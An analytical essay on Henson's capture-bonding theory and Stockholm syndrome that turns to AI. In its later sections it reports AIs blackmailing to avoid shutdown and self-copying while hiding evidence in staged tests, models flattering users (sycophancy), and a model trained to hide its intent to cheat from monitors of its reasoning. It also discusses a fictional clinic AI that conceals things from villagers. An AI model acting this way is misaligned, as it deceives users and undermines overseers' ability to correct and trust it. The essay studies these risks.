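Archaeologists have found massacres that fit this pattern. In an exchange quoted by William Flynn Wallace (2018) in *Rick Warren on religion*, Henson cited Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed more than 500 of a village's roughly 800 people in about 1325. Young women are scarce among the bones, so the attackers probably took them away. Young women were also missing from a mass grave of at least 26 people at Schöneck-Kilianstädten in Germany, dated to about 5000 BC. But at Potočani in Croatia, the 41 people killed about 6,200 years ago included nearly equal numbers of males and females. At Nataruk in Kenya, the hunter-gatherers killed included a woman in late pregnancy. Raiders evidently spared women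 in some attacks and not in others, and some of the women missing from the graves may have escaped.

Apart from Nataruk, these are all cases of people who grew crops. The theory is about hunter-gatherers, although the capture of women is also a recurring subject in foragers' oral traditions. This gap matters less than it might seem, because a modest rate of capture would have a large effect. As an illustration, suppose that raiders take one woman in ten in every generation. Free women and captives who bond each raise two children, while captives who do not bond raise one. Women without the bonding gene then average

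*0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9*

children, 5 percent fewer than women with it. Men gain nothing from the gene, so the difference across both sexes is about 2.5 percent. At that rate, a gene that starts in one person in a hundred becomes nearly universal in about 400 generations, or 10,000 years. The capture of women need not go back a million years for the hypothesis to work.

The calculation assumes that bonding saves the captive. If a woman who hates her captors but obeys them raises just as many children, the gene has no advantage. Up de Graff describes women who died because they resisted, so his account shows a benefit from submission but is not evidence about affection. Helena Valero, whom Yanomamö warriors kidnapped as a girl, lived among the Yanomamö for two decades, survived several attempts on her life and had children there before she escaped. She had succeeded in evolutionary terms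 but still wanted to leave. Henson drew this distinction between submission and bonding for chimpanzees. Males that lead a female away from the group can be brutal to her at first. He noted that she stops trying to escape after a few beatings, but he would not call this a bond.

### Hostages and the Stockholm syndrome

Henson's evidence for the trait came largely from Stockholm syndrome, the supposed tendency of hostages to side with their captors. In August 1973 Jan-Erik Olsson tried to rob a bank in Stockholm and took four employees hostage. Dunning (2015) recounts in *How Real Is the Stockholm Syndrome?* that the police brought Clark Olofsson, a friend of Olsson's, from prison at Olsson's request, and that the two men spent six days in the vault with the hostages until the police used tear gas. The hostages said afterwards that the robbers had not mistreated them and that they had been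 more frightened of the police. Nils Bejerot, a psychiatrist who assisted in the negotiations, coined the term "Stockholm syndrome".

Kristin Enmark, one of the hostages, has long rejected the diagnosis. During the siege she phoned the prime minister, Olof Palme, and pleaded with him to let the robbers leave and take her with them. By her account, he refused and suggested that she might have to be content with dying at her post. She has also said that Bejerot made his diagnosis without ever speaking to her. She had good reason to think that a police assault might kill her, so trusting Olsson more than the police may have been sound judgement. But fear of the police does not explain why Olofsson later became friends with one of the hostages and her family.

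The Stockholm siege is a poor example of capture-bonding because the rescuers were just outside throughout. In Henson's account, a captive delays switching loyalty in case her own people rescue her.

Estimates of how often hostages bond with their captors vary widely, and writers attribute both 8 percent and 27 percent to the FBI. The encyclopedia article *Stockholm syndrome* attributes the first to a 1999 FBI report on more than 1,200 incidents, in which 92 percent of victims showed no sign of the syndrome. Some of the other 8 percent had only turned against the police, usually because negotiations were going slowly, and excluding them lowers the figure to 5 percent. The 27 percent probably comes from *Understanding Stockholm Syndrome* (2007), by De Fabrique, Romano and colleagues, an article in the FBI's bulletin on how negotiators can use the bond to keep hostages alive. Both numbers are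 cited as findings from the same FBI database, so the gap may reflect later cases or a looser definition. By either figure, most hostages do not bond with their captors. But police sieges are usually short and rescue is close at hand, so they are weak evidence for or against Henson's theory.

Psychiatrists have never recognised the syndrome as a diagnosis. A review of the professional literature cited by the Polyvagal Institute found no validated criteria for it and little research of value. The lack of agreed criteria is a more serious objection to Henson than the lack of a diagnosis, because researchers cannot establish how common these bonds are until they agree on what counts as one. A normal evolved response would not be a disorder, so it would not need to appear in the diagnostic manuals.

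Experiments provide limited evidence about capture-bonding. In a 1994 study that Dunning describes, researchers staged a stressful captivity with volunteers as hostages. "Terrorists" who were friendlier and less domineering built more rapport with them, as one would expect in any setting. The volunteers knew they would not be killed, so the study left out the central part of Henson's trigger.

### Bonding or appeasement?

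In 2007, the psychiatrists Chris Cantor and John Price proposed a rival evolutionary explanation in a paper that cites *Sex, Drugs, and Cults*. They argued that captives appease a dangerous superior by giving in and showing goodwill. Monkeys and apes often return to an attacker for comfort after a fight, which ethologists call reverted escape. A defeated chimpanzee that went to other chimpanzees instead might seem to be gathering allies and provoke another attack. A human captive often has only the captor to turn to. Persaud and Bruggen report that Cantor and Price saw the same behaviour in battered women who make up with their partners, and thought it might be beyond the victim's control.

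Appeasement needs fewer assumptions than capture-bonding. It builds on behaviour seen in many social animals, and it would help anyone cornered by a stronger individual, whether or not raiders ever carried off women. It also fits what survivors report. In *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, one woman describes keeping silent because it calmed her partner's anger while she gradually planned her way out, behaviour that an observer could easily have mistaken for attachment.

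In 2023 Rebecca Bailey and colleagues proposed replacing "Stockholm syndrome", a term they considered insensitive to survivors, with "appeasement". The group included Jaycee Dugard, whose kidnapper held her from 1991 to 2009. Elizabeth Smart, another kidnapping survivor and one of Henson's examples, recalls in the Elizabeth Smart Foundation's *Fight, Flight, Freeze, or Appease* that after her rescue people often said she had Stockholm syndrome. Bailey and colleagues based their explanation of appeasement on polyvagal theory, an account of how the nervous system responds to danger. Many physiologists dispute that theory, and Schlote (2023), in *History of the term 'appeasement'*, challenged the group's history of the concept. Neither dispute affects Cantor and Price's argument, which rests on animal behaviour.

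Both explanations can be true, since appeasement might turn into real attachment over a long captivity, but they lead to different predictions. Appeasement should fade once the captor has lost all power over the victim, whereas a captive who has truly bonded should still care about the captor and feel less for her old group. If Henson is right, women should also bond more readily than men in the same situation, and women of childbearing age most of all, because where raiders killed the men and kept the women, only women had much to gain from bonding. If the response is appeasement, it should depend on how helpless the captive is, and a helpless man should respond much as a woman does. Henson's theory still allows for some bonding in men, because they inherit the same genes and raiders sometimes adopted captured boys.

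There appears to be no direct test of this prediction. The blog post *Evolution and the Stockholm Syndrome* (2008) suggests that young women are the most likely to develop the syndrome, but describes data as extremely hard to find. Famous cases don't allow a fair comparison, because men who abduct strangers and hold them for years mostly choose girls and young women. A better test would compare men and women held together by the same captors, and interview them long after their release, when they no longer had anyone to appease.

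## What Henson's psychology implies for AI

If people become ready for war when they expect to get poorer, preventing war means keeping income per head from falling. Income per head grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of population growth. If output grows by 2 percent a year and population by 3, the average person is about 18 percent poorer after twenty years. If population grows by 1 percent instead, the average person is about 22 percent richer. Henson explains the IRA's decline this way, and in 2004 he treated birth control and better technology as the ways out of a shortage.

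Cheap energy is an obvious goal for technology, because farms, factories and transport all depend on it. Henson has worked on energy since 2007, mainly on satellites that would collect sunlight in space and send the power to Earth. The case for these satellites depends on launch costs, waste heat and the price of the electricity, not on whether his theory of war is correct.

Even on Henson's own account, growth alone may not be enough to keep the peace. If people judge their prospects against what they are used to, a country that grew quickly on cheap energy and then lost it could be in more danger of war than one that had always been poor. The Embers' finding about unpredictable disasters suggests that food reserves and insurance might do as much for peace as growth does.

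Income per head can also be misleading, because it can rise while a large part of the population expects to get poorer. AI could have this effect.

### Job loss as a trigger

An AI that does someone's work more cheaply raises output, but its owners may take the gains while the worker earns less or nothing. On Henson's theory, people would become readier to believe hostile things about outsiders as soon as they expected layoffs, before any happened. Well-paid professionals might react as strongly as anyone, because they are used to higher incomes. This is an inference from the theory, not a forecast by Henson.

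The 2025 evidence on AI's effect on employment was mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. The Yale Budget Lab, however, found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole.

Most research on the political effects of automation concerns industrial robots. A man who lost a factory job to a robot and now works as a security guard looks safe from automation if researchers consider only his present job. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig avoided this problem in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before automation, how easily machines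 could do those jobs, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots, then combined these into a measure of exposure. In 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people with more exposure supported the radical right more. The result held after the researchers controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism and exposure to globalisation.

Thomas Kurer came closer to Henson's trigger in *The Declining Middle* (2020). Using surveys that followed the same people over time in three rich democracies, he concluded that perceived relative decline, rather than actual impoverishment, drives support for right-wing populists. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed blame?* (2022) bears on the choice of target. In a 2016 national survey, American workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour immigration restrictions.

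This is roughly what Henson would expect, but other results fit his theory less well. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but their views on immigration, trade and welfare did not change. These experiments do not refute Henson, because reading about a threat has a much weaker effect than living with one. The historical record is harder to reconcile with his theory. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. Far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 percent on average after financial crises, but the researchers saw no similar effect after ordinary recessions or other kinds of severe economic shock, even though these also worsen people's prospects. Financial crises may differ because they leave voters with someone to blame. If so,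 expected hardship alone is not enough to trigger even hostile voting.

Hostile voting is also very different from war. A vote carries almost no personal risk, while Henson's theory is meant to explain why people risk their lives. Voters may also back a radical-right party over taxes or out of disgust with its rivals. Such parties have joined governments in Austria, Italy and Finland, and none of those countries then attacked a neighbour. Job losses from AI also differ economically from famine. A tribe facing famine has too little food for everyone, so taking land from others may save it. AI would put people out of work by producing more with less labour, and a government could tax the gains and pay those who lost their income. That would remove the privation without taking anything from another country.

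### The clinic that wanted a good opinion

Henson had imagined a much more generous use of advanced technology. In 2007 the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology published his short story "The Clinic Seed—Africa", set in the 2040s after some catastrophe has ravaged the continent. A foundation is planting almost a million automated clinics there, one for every 350 people. This implies a population of about 350 million, well under half of Africa's in 2007.

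Two of the planters bring a 240-kilogram seed, full of microscopic machines, to a village of the Tamberma people and exchange it for a monkey skull. The seed grows a solar collector, pushes roots down to water and starts up an AI, which names itself Suskulan. Its designers have given it selected human traits, chiefly a wish for the good opinion of humans and other clinics, and a few limits that no human has. Its first patient is a five-year-old boy with a parasitic tumour. Suskulan cures him in a morning and reports the case, and people and other clinics congratulate it. Within five months it has treated everyone in the village. When the harvest fails, it restores the villagers' body fat directly, so they survive a drought that in Henson's theory might have sent their ancestors to war.

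Suskulan later gains the ability to run a patient's mind partly outside the brain, and uses it on Zaba, a twelve-year-old girl shot through the spine. By the end of 2045, few people in the region still live in physical bodies. In the final scene of Henson (2007), the last family has moved into a simulated world, and some of the village elders live in simulated palaces with dozens of simulated servants. Suskulan asks the elders whether a leopard may sleep in one of their empty houses. They agree after it promises to chase the leopard away if anyone comes back.

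Suskulan never turns on the villagers. They can return to physical life whenever they like, but nobody wants to. Whether this is a happy ending depends on whether a simulated life is as good as a physical one and whether the villagers understood the choice well enough when they made it.

### Drexler and Clark on what AIs want

In *Fwd*, a message to the ExI chat and extropolis mailing lists on 21 November, Henson (2025) recalled giving this AI a few human motives, mainly the wish to be well thought of. "It seemed like a good idea," he wrote, and he asked how it could go wrong. He was forwarding a new essay, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler and Henson had written two papers together on space manufacturing in the 1970s.

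Drexler argued that people expect an intelligent system to have drives because every intelligence they have known came from biological evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that fail to keep themselves alive leave no descendants, so self-preservation underlies all their other drives. AI developers select a model's numerical settings, design and training methods according to how well the resulting system performs tasks, which doesn't reward the system for preserving itself. Drexler wrote that this process produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and otherwise pursues nothing.

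If he is right, there is no need to give an AI a wish for approval to keep its other wishes in check. Drexler proposed dividing large projects among systems that draft plans, people who choose between the plans, systems that carry out limited tasks and systems that check the results. Suskulan does nearly all of this itself, from diagnosis to construction under the village.

Drexler compared AI systems to domestic animals, which people have bred to be useful and pleasing, but he did not conclude that AI is safe. He worried more about systems that please people in harmful ways than about systems that fight for survival. Social media feeds already do harm by holding attention, which is what their designers selected them to do. He expected AI to become very good at giving people what they appear to want, at the expense of their judgement and abilities. An approval motive would push AI in the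 same direction. The empty village in Henson's story could almost illustrate Drexler's warning, although Henson wrote the story eighteen years earlier.

John Clark, a member of the list, was surprised that Drexler still held this view. He cited AIs that had used blackmail to avoid being switched off, and others that had copied themselves to another server and tried to hide the evidence. He also argued that any intelligent system knows it can achieve nothing while it is off, so it will try to stay on.

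The incidents Clark had in mind came from staged tests, but they show that systems without an evolutionary past can act to preserve themselves. Drexler had allowed for this. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns in some situations. Drexler thought developers could train such behaviour away because it is learned, whereas a basic drive would be much harder to remove. Clark's second argument requires an AI with a goal that matters to it beyond the present task, and Drexler denied that an AI would have such a goal by default. Which of them is right therefore depends on whether developers keep giving AIs limited tasks or build systems that pursue their own aims for months.

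Clark's appeal to Alan Turing is weaker. He claimed Turing had proved that a mind with one fixed goal could not work, because it would get caught in an endless loop. Turing actually proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An AI with a fixed goal can escape most loops by setting itself a time limit.

Neither man directly answered Henson's question about approval. An approval-seeking AI might accept being switched off because people would disapprove if it resisted. Or it might resist in secret to keep earning approval.

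### Approval as a human drive

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked on almost the same question through neuroscience. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he described a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. When someone is talking to a friend, Zoe, and each is paying attention to the other, the speaker feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems upset. The effect carries over to when Zoe is absent and the speaker only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day in most people and leads them to seek credit and status, but also to follow norms and take pride in doing so when nobody is watching.

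This resembles the attention-reward that Henson blames for cults' hold on their members, but Byrnes rejects the kind of evolutionary psychology Henson relies on, in which selection builds separate mental mechanisms for particular problems. He argues that status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, because the brain has to learn its concepts from scratch. In his account, a simpler reaction to other people's feelings produces status-seeking, pride and norm-following together. An AI designer who told a machine to seek status or praise would copy one result of this reaction but leave out the reaction itself, which also makes people honest in private.

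Byrnes finds some hope in the human case. People who care what others think will normally change how they help if they see that their help is disliked. They can also welcome a change in their own values, whereas an AI that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to stop anyone from changing that aim. People also seldom start strange long-term schemes, because the first steps bring no approval. These are reasons to want something like Approval Reward in a powerful AI, but an AI whose values follow approval has no particular reason to keep good values once the people around it admire bad ones.

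Nobody yet knows how to build Approval Reward into an AI. Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following them, and to become deceptive and ruthless underneath. The button responds to behaviour, whereas he thinks human Approval Reward responds partly to a person's own thoughts and plans, so a dishonest plan can feel bad before anyone discovers it. The details of how this works in humans are still unclear, and an AI does not grow up at human speed, with a human body, in a human society. Even a working method might lose out to cheaper ones that competitors use.

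His answer also depends on what kind of AI people build. Systems that learn mainly by trial and error will have no Approval Reward unless programmers add it. Language models imitate people, so they already behave to some extent as if they had it. Pessimists think this behaviour is shallow and will break down as the models improve, and Byrnes does not take a side. He expects advanced AI to come from a different design, but more than a billion people now use language models, so whether the pessimists are right is the more urgent question.

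### Whose approval, and how an AI wins it

Language models already show what can go wrong when a system learns to please. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy, which means putting flattery or agreement ahead of truth, in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more, so a developer who trains on user ratings will tend to make the problem worse.

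A simple example, which is not Henson's or Byrnes's, shows why skill matters. Suppose that a flattering answer earns 10 units of approval and an honest one earns 6, and that a user who discovers the flattery takes back 20. If *d* is the chance of discovery, an AI that wants as much approval as possible will flatter whenever

*10 − 20d > 6*

which is whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. A clumsy AI with this motive stays honest, and a more skilful one does not. Asking it to care about long-term approval may not help. Byrnes has argued that a ruthless AI which wants people to be pleased in the short term will tell them what sounds right, while one which wants them to be pleased in the end has a reason to take control and reshape their minds.

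The natural remedy is to reward good thoughts instead of good behaviour, but training on an AI's written reasoning can teach it to leave out its bad intentions. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer wrote down that it meant to. The kind of conscience Byrnes describes would have to respond to what the AI is actually planning, which researchers cannot yet read reliably.

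Concealment also helps the clinics in Henson's story win approval. Suskulan appears as a very old man because it predicts from its database that the Tamberma will accept a male spirit most readily, though it does tell the elders that it is not a man. One of the planters hopes never to meet another child with a laptop who can explain to the elders what clinic seeds do. After Zaba's parents leave her at the clinic, Suskulan moves her body underground and replaces it with a likeness that has the same wounds. Her mother later sits holding the likeness's hand. All of this is meant kindly, and the villagers would probably have approved of the cures anyway. But their approval is weak evidence that the clinic treats them well, because the clinic controls so much of what they see.

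Suskulan also enjoys congratulations from the network of clinics. A million clinics with the same design and updates are likely to make the same mistakes, so praise from other clinics is a poor check on any one of them. Henson had described the same danger at Jonestown.

An approval-seeking AI could also make war more likely by the route Henson described. He compared the spread of hostile ideas to an amplifier, and an AI that agreed with frightened people would raise the gain. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues dealt with quarrels between individuals, so extending them to hatred between groups is a guess. But if a village expected a famine and blamed its neighbours, a clinic that sought the villagers' approval would have a reason to agree with them, and only the limits its designers had added would stop it.
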